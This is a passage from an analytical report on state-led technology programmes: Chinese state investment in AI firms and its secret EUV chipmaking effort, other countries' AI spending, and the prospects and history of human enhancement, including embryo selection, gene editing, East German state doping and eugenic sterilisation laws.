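The fund's most discussed investment is in DeepSeek, which raised more than $7.4 billion in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested about $3 billion and the state fund about $150 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The fund had once planned to lead the round.

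Liang arranged the deal to keep control. Most outside investors put their money into a partnership that he manages, and the partnership invested in DeepSeek. They can profit if the company does well, but they have no votes and can't sell for five years. Only the state fund bought shares directly, with voting rights and no lock-up, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which repeats a report by The Information.

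The fund ended up with 0.28% of the company and Liang has 81.6%, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), an analysis of Chinese company filings. This fits the other source's figures, since $150 million is 0.3% of $50 billion. The state can't outvote Liang with that stake. It may have wanted a formal place inside the company, or it may have wanted more and been unable to get it.

State money is easier to miss at Moonshot, another leading developer. None of its 13 direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen traced their owners and found that 18 government bodies together hold 18.1% of the Chinese operating company. The national pension fund has 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, and each of the others has less. A pension fund and a city finance bureau probably want different things from an AI company, so their combined stake gives the state much less control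 than a single shareholder with 18.1% would have.

Beijing also has more influence than its shareholdings suggest, because a Chinese company has to worry about regulators whoever owns it. Angela Huyue Zhang compares the government to the operator of a digital platform, which draws firms in with subsidies, sets rules for how they deal with one another and makes it hard to leave. She says the state invested in DeepSeek to get DeepSeek's models adapted to Chinese chips. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend processors, which gives every developer who builds on V4 a reason to buy Chinese hardware.

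Her explanation, which describes industrial policy, fits the fund's purpose and the small size of the stake. WireScreen examined five leading start-ups and found that Tencent, which trains its own models, has invested in all of them. To merge its developers into one project, Beijing would have to take apart a market in which rivals finance one another.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

There is evidence that China's leaders take AGI seriously. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, told officials to attach importance to developing it. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions exploring ways to develop it. However, the Chinese phrase in such documents, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks, so an English translation that uses "AGI" may sound more ambitious than the original.

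Some state-backed institutes are clearly trying to build AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, who had left a professorship in Los Angeles. Zhu has urged the government to treat AGI as it treated China's early nuclear weapons and satellites. He doubts that language models understand what they produce. His institute is instead developing a simulated child in a virtual home, where it is meant to learn from few examples and form its own goals. Peking University and the city of Wuhan support related research there on AI that learns from the physical world and on simulating how a society behaves.

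These institutes show that the Chinese state is funding more than one route to AGI, which would be valuable if language models reached a limit, but they don't show a national race. Zhu's proposal for a national programme suggests he thought none existed, since otherwise he would have had little need to ask for one.

Stronger documentary evidence suggests that Beijing puts economic use first. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government wants new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can check progress against these targets, whereas the line on AGI has no deadline, budget or test of success. RAND's analysts and the China specialist Kyle Chan also concluded that AGI is not Beijing's main aim.

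Part of the dispute comes from treating China as a single actor. Liang, who controls DeepSeek, one of the country's best laboratories, has promised its investors that he will keep pursuing AGI. Beijing can want AI in factories and hospitals while companies under its authority try to build something far more capable. If one of them came close, the government could change its mind quickly.

So the use-first reading fits the public evidence better, though it is more reliable for 2026 than for 2030. A secret programme is possible, but it would need very large numbers of chips, and Chinese developers don't have enough even for their public work.

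### China's own Manhattan Project, for chips

In December 2025 Reuters reported on a secret Chinese effort to build a machine for printing advanced chips and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Export controls keep Chinese companies from buying such machines from ASML.

The machines draw circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older machines use 193-nanometre light, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. To make EUV light, a laser hits tens of thousands of tin droplets every second and turns them into a hot gas that emits it. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use very smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

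According to Reuters, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, with thousands of engineers involved. Some recruits worked under false names.

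This project fits the definition much better than any other government AI effort. The state directs it, one company coordinates the work, and the goal has a date and a clear test. Its cost is unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether it meets the remaining criterion, high spending relative to national income.

It also suits a Manhattan-style programme unusually well. Machines of this kind already exist, so the engineers know that the goal is possible and roughly how to reach it. The bomb's designers knew this too, but nobody knows it about AGI. The state also cares far more about having the machine than about its price.

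The Chinese effort could still fail. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but its machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019. The Chinese team can study the finished product, which should save years, but it must still find suppliers for mirrors and other parts that few companies can make. Even after a machine prints a few chips in a laboratory, it would need much more work to run reliably in a factory.

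If it works, China would gain a supply of advanced chips that Washington couldn't cut off. That would remove the main obstacle to a Chinese programme for advanced AI, though probably not before the 2030s.

### Europe, Britain, the Gulf, Japan and India

The European Union is paying for shared computing. In 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip equals 2.5 of Nvidia's H100s, all five together would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the largest American data centre had in 2026. The Commission has also started RAISE, a research body that pools scientists, data and computing for AI in science. Its pilot began with €107 million. RAISE supports many projects rather than building one machine as CERN did, although people sometimes call it a CERN for AI.

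Britain has a government supercomputer for AI research in Bristol, with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British companies. It has also built a respected institute that tests other countries' models. Testing lets a government learn about the most advanced AI at a small fraction of the cost of developing it, but gives the government no control over who develops it.

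The Gulf states have entered AI by investing in American companies. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, and investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX invested in Anthropic. The Emirates are also building a very large data-centre campus with American partners. The Gulf rulers can commit money quickly, but they depend on American companies for chips and models, so the US government could stop them.

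Japan plans more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI by 2030, including investments and loan guarantees. Over seven years that is about 0.2% of GDP a year, which is half the Manhattan Project's share but a larger share than Genesis or the Chinese AI fund. But the money supports a whole industry, including Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make some of the world's most advanced chips. In 2024 India approved an AI mission of about $1.2 billion over five years. The mission rents out computing power at subsidised prices and supports developers who train models in Indian languages.

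None of these is a Manhattan-style programme for advanced AI. Most of them give local researchers and companies better access to AI, or some protection if a foreign supplier cuts them off. A mid-sized country can achieve either without building the world's most capable model.

### How the two leaders compare

American companies have far more private money than Chinese ones. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money, so the true gap is smaller, but it is still very large. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 raised $122 billion, about 16 times as much as DeepSeek's first round.

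The gap may be narrowing slightly. DeepSeek soon raised money again. Press reports put the round at $12 billion in October and $15 billion in November, when *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) named Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the backers. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion this autumn at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics reported that the company cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about the cost of data centres, and that it had received about $11 billion by 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

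Measuring compute is harder. In a 2025 study of large AI clusters, Epoch AI found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The study covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose theirs, so the Chinese share is especially uncertain.

American and Chinese models are much closer in ability than the two countries' money or chips would suggest. Epoch combined many tests into one index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each new American record. From 2023 to the start of 2026, they took 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Published research and distillation probably help them keep up. The average may have changed during 2026, and test scores can miss weaknesses that appear in daily use.

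| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion, leaving out much state money |
| Compute | About 75% of known large clusters (2025) | About 15% of known large clusters (2025) |
| Best models | Set every record on Epoch's index from 2023 to early 2026 | About seven months behind on average |
| State ownership of leading developers | Talks about a 5% stake in OpenAI, with no known deal | 0.28% of DeepSeek and 18.1% of Moonshot's operating company, according to WireScreen |
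| Other state control | Contracts, export controls and a voluntary accord | Regulation, state investors and pressure to use Chinese chips |
| State project most like the Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission, which has one of the four features | The EUV machine, which has at least three |

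## How could people be enhanced, by how much and how soon?

A state that fell behind in AI might try to make its people more capable instead. The largest claimed gains are from genetic methods. Implants and drugs would show results much sooner, but there is much less reason to expect large gains from them.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is possible because a couple's embryos differ as siblings do, each inheriting a random half of each parent's DNA. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and adds up the estimated effects of its genetic variants to get a polygenic score. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. IVF patients in some countries can already buy scores for disease risk, according to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, and the American company Herasight also sells one for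 intelligence.

The average benefit follows from a short formula:

expected gain = *m* × *s* × *a*

- *m* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1). It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.
- *s* is the genetic spread in IQ among siblings.
- *a* is the accuracy of the score, meaning its correlation with the real effect of the genes. A useless score has an accuracy of 0 and a perfect one has 1.

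IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, the genetic variance among siblings is half of that, or a quarter of the total. The genetic standard deviation among siblings is then 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points.

With ten embryos and a perfectly predictive score, the expected gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the same figure. That figure came from a simulation of 10 million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work.

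Real scores are much less accurate. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) used one that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among young Greek men. If genes account for 50% of the variance, the score captured 8.6% of the genetic part, and its accuracy was the square root of that, about 0.29. The formula then gives a gain of 3.4 IQ points for ten embryos. In the paper's simulations of embryos from 500 imaginary couples, the gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the usual yield of an IVF cycle.

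### Do the scores work between siblings?

Polygenic scores have improved since 2019, and the best now explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes (Lin, 2026, *What do polygenic scores really predict?*). But most studies compare unrelated people, who differ in upbringing as well as genes. If a variant happens to be common in well-off families, its weight in a score may reflect the effects of money. That helps the score predict differences between strangers, but it does not help a clinic choose between sibling embryos that would grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore treats tests within families as especially important for companies that sell embryo scores.

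Two recent studies ran such tests on cognitive scores. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), who work at British universities, found that prediction weakened noticeably within families. Herasight reported a smaller drop in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (April 2026). Among 4,642 sibling pairs in Britain, its score had a correlation of 0.36 with a reasoning test, against 0.41 when the researchers ignored family ties.

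The reasoning test had only 13 questions, and the noise in such a short test hides part of any real relationship, so Herasight's researchers also corrected for measurement error. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability (0.607) raised it to 0.46. Adding a smaller American sample brought the corrected figure to 0.45. Siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as those of the whole population, so the expected gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15, or a little over 7 points. According to a reader's comment in Aporia, an online magazine, the company's own calculator also gives 7 points.

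The correction is standard, but Herasight has a commercial interest in the result and keeps its method of building the score secret. Outsiders can't verify the score's accuracy, and one of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless the company published the details. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, puts the gain from ten embryos at about 6 points even with the best possible score. Herasight's uncorrected result implies 5.8 points, so the disagreement may be largely about whether the correction is justified.

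The table applies the formula to each score. It gives the average gain in IQ points before any losses during IVF.

| Score | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues' score, 2019 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Herasight's score, uncorrected | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Herasight's score, corrected | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| A perfect score | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Choosing from a thousand embryos would give only about 2.1 times the gain of choosing from ten, or 1.7 times by the rougher approximation that Karavani and colleagues use.

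### From the formula to a child

The highest-scoring embryo often doesn't lead to a birth, which reduces the expected gain from selection. If a couple has five embryos, a clinic transfers them in order of score, and each has a 40% chance of leading to a birth, then a child who is born comes from the top embryo only about 43% of the time. The average gain would fall from the 2.5 points that Karavani and colleagues expected to about 1.1. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, modelled losses at each stage for two groups of real IVF patients and found gains of only 0.4 and 0.7 points with the best score available in 2016.

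Individual results also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a future genetic score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. If average parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below average. The team also examined 28 large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

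Selecting for several traits at once reduces the gain in each. If a programme gives equal weight to two unrelated traits, each improves by about 71% as much as it would if selected for alone.

Most of the underlying data come from people of European descent, and the results apply much less well to others (Medical Xpress, 2019). In Herasight's American sample, the score kept 66% of its strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children. The East Asian figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 136 children, but it would reduce a 7-point gain to about 4. A Chinese programme would therefore benefit from a large Chinese database. A state could help because military entrance tests and national examinations measure ability better than a 13-question test, and few companies could link such results to DNA.

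A modest average gain could still interest a government that wants more exceptional scientists. About 1,350 in every million people have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by 7 points without changing the spread, that number would rise to about 5,700. But the programme would need a million selected births to produce the 4,300 extra people, many of whom would choose careers outside research.

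For ordinary users, then, selection seems to offer a small advantage with uncertain drawbacks. According to an article in Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and companies face little pressure to disclose the studies behind their services.

### Several generations in a laboratory

Much larger claims depend on repeating the selection before anybody is born. Shulman and Bostrom describe a cycle with four steps:

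1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and keep the ones with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, within about six months.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make another group of embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, then transfer an embryo to a woman's womb.

Selecting among ten embryos with a perfect score would gain 11.5 IQ points in one round. If every round worked as well as the first, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. They would add 73 points with Herasight's corrected accuracy and 34 with the 2019 score. *Iterated embryo selection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the theoretical gain as several standard deviations, each of which is 15 IQ points.

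Later rounds would probably gain less than the first, because selection uses up the differences between embryos that it depends on. Many variants in a score are also only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect the trait, and each new generation shuffles the DNA and separates some markers from those variants. It is also unclear what an IQ of 200 would mean, because the tests rank people against one another and there is nobody to compare such a person with.

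Some evidence suggests that genetic effects keep adding up at the extremes. Karavani and colleagues cite an exceptionally tall professional basketball player whose polygenic score for height was more than four standard deviations above average. But this is a single case, and height is a simpler trait than intelligence.

The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. A stem cell must shuffle its DNA and go from two copies of each chromosome to one without mistakes. It must also reset the chemical marks on its DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs mature among supporting cells in the ovary, so a laboratory would need those too. Repeated selection requires all this to work ten times in a row without accumulating damage. According to Branwen, most progress had been in rats and mice, with some in human cells.

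Making eggs in a laboratory would be valuable even without repeated rounds of selection, because a couple could choose among a hundred embryos instead of five. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that making eggs this way is a priority for Herasight. Doctors could also use the technique to treat infertility, so private investors may fund its development whether or not a state wants enhanced children. Sparrow (2013), in *In vitro eugenics*, suggests that scientists might also breed several generations of human cells to study inherited disorders.

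A state might then be better able to pay for the repeated rounds. Branwen guesses that the first set of embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Almost no couple could afford that, but a programme could spread the cost over thousands of children.

Finding parents would be harder. The children would be less closely related to the people raising them, and the programme would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. But attitudes could change. Approval of IVF was also low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then rose sharply.

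Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* predicts that selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over 50 years. It predicts very large changes only if laboratory-grown eggs and sperm work in humans, which would allow many rounds of selection instead of one.

### Rewriting the embryo's DNA

Editing can add a variant that neither parent carries, whereas selection can only choose among the combinations that two parents produce. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to lead a cutting protein to a chosen stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it can copy in a change from a template that scientists supply. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, twins in whom he had attempted a single change meant to protect them from HIV.

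Most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, so one edit has little effect. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated what might happen if clinics could safely edit many variants at once. Ten edits reduced the predicted lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6% and of schizophrenia from 1% to 0.1%. The predicted risk of depression fell only from 15% to 9%.

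These effects are much larger than selection can produce. Visscher and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation through selection. With Herasight's corrected accuracy, the formula above gives a figure of about 750 embryos for IQ, which would still be far more than IVF can supply.

The disease results don't carry over easily to intelligence, which the team didn't model. Five edits lowered the predicted level of harmful cholesterol by about five standard deviations because a few rare variants protect strongly against high levels. A typical variant changes a trait by less than 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ means less than 0.15 points. At that rate, raising IQ by 15 points would take at least a hundred edits, all of them correct.

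Editing embryos requires knowing which genetic variants cause a trait, while selecting them requires only variants that predict it. Suppose variant A improves memory and variant B does nothing, but people nearly always inherit them together. A clinic could select embryos using a score that includes B, because B still predicts memory, but editing B would achieve nothing. Scientists currently know very few of the variants that cause common diseases. Visscher and colleagues assumed in their calculation that every edited variant was a cause, and they tested how much mistakes would matter. When they assumed that the two most important variants for heart disease were markers rather than causes, the predicted reduction in risk fell from 32-fold to less than 10-fold.

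A correctly identified variant may also affect several traits. Some variants that protect against one disease raise the risk of another, and some have different roles before and after birth. Variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has often removed them because they do harm. Herasight's researchers looked for such trade-offs in their intelligence score and found mostly favourable associations, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. That is reassuring about small differences within the normal range, but an embryo with a hundred edits might be well outside that range.

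Editing can also damage DNA in the wrong place. When Visscher and colleagues assumed at least a 20% chance of an unintended change and substantial harm from each one, the predicted health and fertility of edited people fell considerably. New tools cause fewer unintended changes, and scientists have engineered versions of CRISPR that make dozens of edits. But a clinic that checks a few cells from an embryo can't be sure that all the other cells are the same.

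The effect of a genetic variant may depend on the rest of a person's DNA and on their environment. This would make results from one population an unreliable guide to another, as with polygenic scores. Studies so far suggest that most effects add together, which would limit the problem. However, a rare and harmful combination of variants might never have appeared in the data.

Visscher and colleagues think it may become technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of causal variants in about 30 years, around 2055, but they call it highly uncertain whether this would be practical or desirable. It could happen sooner, since CRISPR editing was 13 years old when they wrote and regulators had already approved a treatment based on it. A government could pay for larger genetic databases and more laboratory tests of individual variants, but it couldn't safely skip the years of checking what the edits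 do.

### Copying a person or writing a genome

Cloning would not require knowing what any gene does. A laboratory would put the DNA of an outstanding person into an egg, and the child would be that person's identical twin, born decades later. The twin would probably be less exceptional, since outstanding achievement also depends on upbringing and luck. Branwen estimates that copying the most gifted donors could still give a gain of three to four standard deviations, but he expects nobody to do it on a large scale soon. Scientists have done little research on human cloning, many countries ban it, and few couples want a child related to only one of them or to neither.

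In principle, scientists could also build a whole genome chemically, with the best-scoring variant at every position. Branwen puts the cost at between $30 million and $1 billion, though synthesis is not yet accurate or reliable enough. A state could afford this more easily than a company, but the project would depend on the same uncertain scores and would produce a person far outside the range of people the scores were based on.

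### Implants and drugs

A brain-computer interface records electrical signals from the brain, and software is trained to match patterns in them to intended movements or words. Some devices also send signals back to the brain. The uses listed in *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, are medical and include relieving Parkinson's disease, helping patients who can't move to communicate, and controlling robot arms.

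Bostrom expected little from brain implants in healthy people, for three reasons. Brain surgery carries serious risks, the eyes and ears already bring in information very well, and the limits on thinking probably lie elsewhere in the brain. Someone who reads faster than they can understand wouldn't gain much from receiving text faster. Bostrom also doubted that people could send thoughts from one brain to another, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

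This argument is twelve years old, and implants have improved since, but better electrodes address only the first objection and perhaps the second. An implant that gave a person instant access to an AI system might be useful, though a phone or headset would provide much of the same benefit without surgery.

Stimulant drugs can keep a tired pilot or surgeon alert through a long shift, but that is different from making them more intelligent. Bostrom thought drugs probably held little promise for raising intelligence. The reading-group notes mention that Branwen would not be surprised if creatine, a common sports supplement, added 3 IQ points in ordinary people. This was an informed guess from 2014, not a trial result.

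Public health measures may raise IQ as much as choosing embryos by the scores now on sale. A comment on the same notes puts the average gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points. Another estimates that removing lead from the environment may have added about 5 points in the United States between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Neither figure comes from a systematic review. Countries that have already fixed these problems can't repeat the gains, but where iodine deficiency persists, iodised salt would be much cheaper than IVF and would reach the whole population.

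### Waiting for the children to grow up

The table assumes that a government starts a programme in 2027 and that a child reaches working age at 18. For repeated selection, it adds five years for ten rounds to 2036, the later of two old forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm. For editing, it uses the 30 years that Visscher and colleagues suggest.

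| Route | Method ready | First births | First 18-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Now | 2028 | 2046 |
| Repeated selection | 2036, plus five years of rounds | 2042 | 2060 |
| Editing many variants | 2055 | 2056 | 2074 |

These dates are optimistic for the last two routes, because one successful birth wouldn't show that a method was safe enough for thousands of children. A research scientist also needs about another decade of training, so even simple selection would contribute little to science before the mid-2050s.

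More money would pay for more births but wouldn't make any child grow up faster, so correcting errors would take far longer than it does in engineering. When the first large reactor at Hanford shut itself down in 1944, the engineers knew within hours and could fix it by loading spare fuel tubes. An AI developer whose training runs last 100 days could complete more than 70 in a row in the 20 years it takes to raise one group of children. If researchers in a genetic programme found in 2046 that their method had worked less well than they hoped, children born using a corrected method would reach working age after 2064.

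Some evidence would come sooner. Researchers can test a new score in days on adult siblings whose DNA and test results they already have, so they can improve the scores without waiting for selected children to grow up. They can test editing and laboratory-grown eggs in animals first. Children can take cognitive tests at nine or ten, though genes predict the results less well at that age than in adulthood. None of this would reveal a harm that appears only in middle age or in the next generation.

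Groves could run several enrichment plants at once and shut down the ones that failed. A genetic programme could also try several methods at once, but each failed method might leave a group of people needing lifelong care. Its managers would therefore have a strong reason to start with few people and wait for the results, which would slow the programme further.

Drugs and implants give much quicker feedback. Researchers can measure an adult's performance within weeks, and the volunteer can stop taking a drug or have a device removed. A state that needed results within a few years would have to rely on these methods, even though the case for large gains is weaker. If companies built AGI in the 2030s, the first children from a selection programme begun in 2027 would still be at school.

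## What have governments done to enhance people, and what do their laws allow?

The clearest case of a state enhancing healthy people is East Germany's secret doping of its athletes, which lasted from the 1960s until the regime fell in 1989. The doping helped win the medals the government wanted and left many athletes ill. Other governments have tried to change the next generation by influencing who has children, and several now pay for research on soldiers' performance. Most of the current push to select or edit embryos comes from private companies.

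### East Germany's State Plan 14.25

East Germany had 17 million people and little international standing, and sport was one of the quickest and cheapest ways to gain some. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) uses secret reports, doctoral theses and police files that survived the regime to reconstruct what its government did.

The main drug was Oral-Turinabol, an anabolic steroid made by the state-owned company Jenapharm. Anabolic steroids are chemically related to testosterone, and they build muscle and let athletes train harder. East German men were taking the tablets by 1966 and women by 1968. A secret 1973 report compared how 40 throwers performed on and off the drug. One woman, who had already trained for almost 14 years, put the shot about two metres further after 11 weeks on two tablets a day. Her distances fell when she stopped taking them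 and rose when she started again, so the drug was very probably the cause.

On 23 October 1974 a commission of East Germany's ruling party approved a nine-page plan that made drugs a regular part of training. The sports medical service would distribute the drugs and keep records, while scientists looked for new substances and ways to beat drug tests. The research programme became known as State Plan 14.25. Officials tried to destroy every copy of the decision, but the secret police, the Stasi, had made one a few days earlier and kept it. Seven ministries took part, and the Stasi ran more than 1,000 informants in sport.

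In weightlifting, coaches and the team doctor proposed which athletes should take steroids, the medical service in Berlin informed its district doctors, and club doctors gave each coach a weekly supply. Inspectors counted leftover tablets, but a black market still developed. Winning brought coaches and athletes higher pay and foreign travel, so many wanted more than their allotted dose.

More than 2,000 East German athletes took the drugs each year. *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport* (Spitzer and Bley, 2026) puts the total at up to 15,000, most of them minors. From 1973 the state tested nearly all children for sporting talent and sent the most promising to sports schools, usually as boarders, where they trained for up to 30 hours a week. The official starting age for steroids was 16, but the rules made an exception for "biological maturity", and some children began in primary school. Coaches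 called the tablets vitamins or hid the drugs in food. Anyone who refused risked losing their education.

### Beating the drug tests

Synthetic steroids leave detectable traces, so about three weeks before a major competition athletes switched to injecting testosterone, which the body also makes. In the early 1980s testers responded by measuring the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related but inactive compound, in urine. They counted a ratio above 6 as doping.

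East German scientists worked out how long each type of testosterone injection took to clear and chose one that brought the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone in urine below the test's limit of 6 within about three days. Jenapharm also made epitestosterone, which had no commercial use. An athlete with a ratio of 12 could pass by injecting enough of it to more than double the epitestosterone in her urine. A laboratory accredited by the International Olympic Committee tested athletes before they travelled, and officials kept home anyone likely to fail. After a shot-putter tested positive in 1977, no East German was publicly caught again.

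### Medals, injuries and trials

East Germany won 577 Olympic medals. In 1977 Manfred Höppner, the doctor who ran much of its drug programme, told the Stasi that the drugs had helped women improve within four years by four to five seconds over 400 metres and by 4.5 to 5 metres in the shot put. The figures overstate the drugs' effect because they include four years of training, but later results suggest the effect was large. Sports bodies began some random testing outside competitions in 1989, and performances then dropped worldwide. The best women's javelin throw of 1996 was more than ten metres short of the 1988 record.

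The doctors recorded the harm as it happened. Women's voices deepened permanently, and some athletes suffered severe liver damage. Surgeons removed breast tissue from 12 male weightlifters. Höppner reported that officials ordered an abortion whenever a woman on the programme became pregnant, because steroids can damage a fetus.

Long-term studies describe very poor health among former athletes who were doped. Spitzer and Bley report that about 75% of those assessed by doctors had osteoarthritis, compared with at most 42% of Germans over 70. In another study, 98% of those doped as minors had suffered a mental disorder at some point. The drugs can't account for all of this, because people who ask for an assessment or volunteer for a study are probably less healthy than other former athletes, and many also endured abuse and extreme training.

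After reunification, prosecutors charged 67 people over the doping programme, and courts convicted 49. Seventeen received suspended prison sentences. The time limit for prosecution ran out in October 2000. Two laws gave 1,643 former athletes a single payment of €10,500 each. Further compensation is hard to get because claimants must prove which drugs they took, and the programme was designed to leave them no proof. In 2024 a federal court ruled that the athletes could not claim under the law for victims of East German administrative injustice, because the doping was not political persecution.

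State Plan 14.25 comes closer to a Manhattan-style programme than any other enhancement effort on record. The state started and directed it, one authority controlled the drugs, and medals gave a clear measure of success. Its cost is unclear but was almost certainly too small a share of national income to meet the definition. Doctors could also see within weeks whether a dose worked, an advantage no genetic programme would have.

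### Eugenic laws in liberal and authoritarian states

Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population by influencing who had children. Most eugenic laws tried to stop people whom officials considered unfit from having children. Thirteen countries had laws before 1945 that allowed sterilisation without consent, according to Amy and Rowlands's *Legalised non-consensual sterilisation*. They included dictatorships and some of the world's most stable democracies.

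Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. American courts struck down most of the early ones, but in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one, allowing a doctor to sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Thirty-one states eventually sterilised more than 65,000 people, and by 1933 California had sterilised more than all the others combined.

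Nazi Germany sterilised up to 400,000 people between 1933 and 1939, according to the European part of *Legalised non-consensual sterilisation*, and went on to murder many disabled people. In Sweden, about 32,000 of an estimated 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975 were involuntary. Women made up 90% of the Swedish cases, according to the Eugenics Archive. Germany sterilised roughly 0.6% of its population in six years. Sweden, a democracy, reached a similar share over forty years, with involuntary cases equal to about 0.5% of its 1935 population.

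Britain had led the world in eugenic thinking but never passed a sterilisation law. In 1934 an official committee recommended legalising sterilisation for groups that included 3.5 million people. The proposal failed mainly because the Labour Party opposed it as an attack on the working class, so organised opposition seems to have protected people better than a liberal constitution did.

Most of these laws remained in force after the war. Japan passed a new one in 1948 and kept it until 1996, and its Supreme Court did not rule it unconstitutional until 2024. In 1995 China began to require medical tests before marriage, and officials could require sterilisation before permitting a marriage.

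Even judged by their own aims, the laws could not have achieved much. Suppose a condition affects one child in 10,000, and only those who inherit two copies of a gene variant have it. About one person in 50 carries a single copy without being ill, and these healthy carriers hold 99% of the copies. If a state sterilised every affected person, the next generation would have one case in 10,201 births instead of one in 10,000. Halving the number of cases would take more than 40 generations, or about a thousand years.

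### Singapore's Graduate Mothers' Scheme

Singapore tried to raise the abilities of its next generation with rewards. In 1983 its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, worried that educated women were having too few children. TheHomeGround Asia's *Feminist flashpoints in Singapore* recounts that the following year the government gave graduate mothers with at least three children priority in choosing their children's primary school. Mothers with certain school qualifications could claim large tax reliefs. The government also offered S$10,000 to some women under 30 without those qualifications if they agreed to be sterilised, and set up a matchmaking service for graduates.

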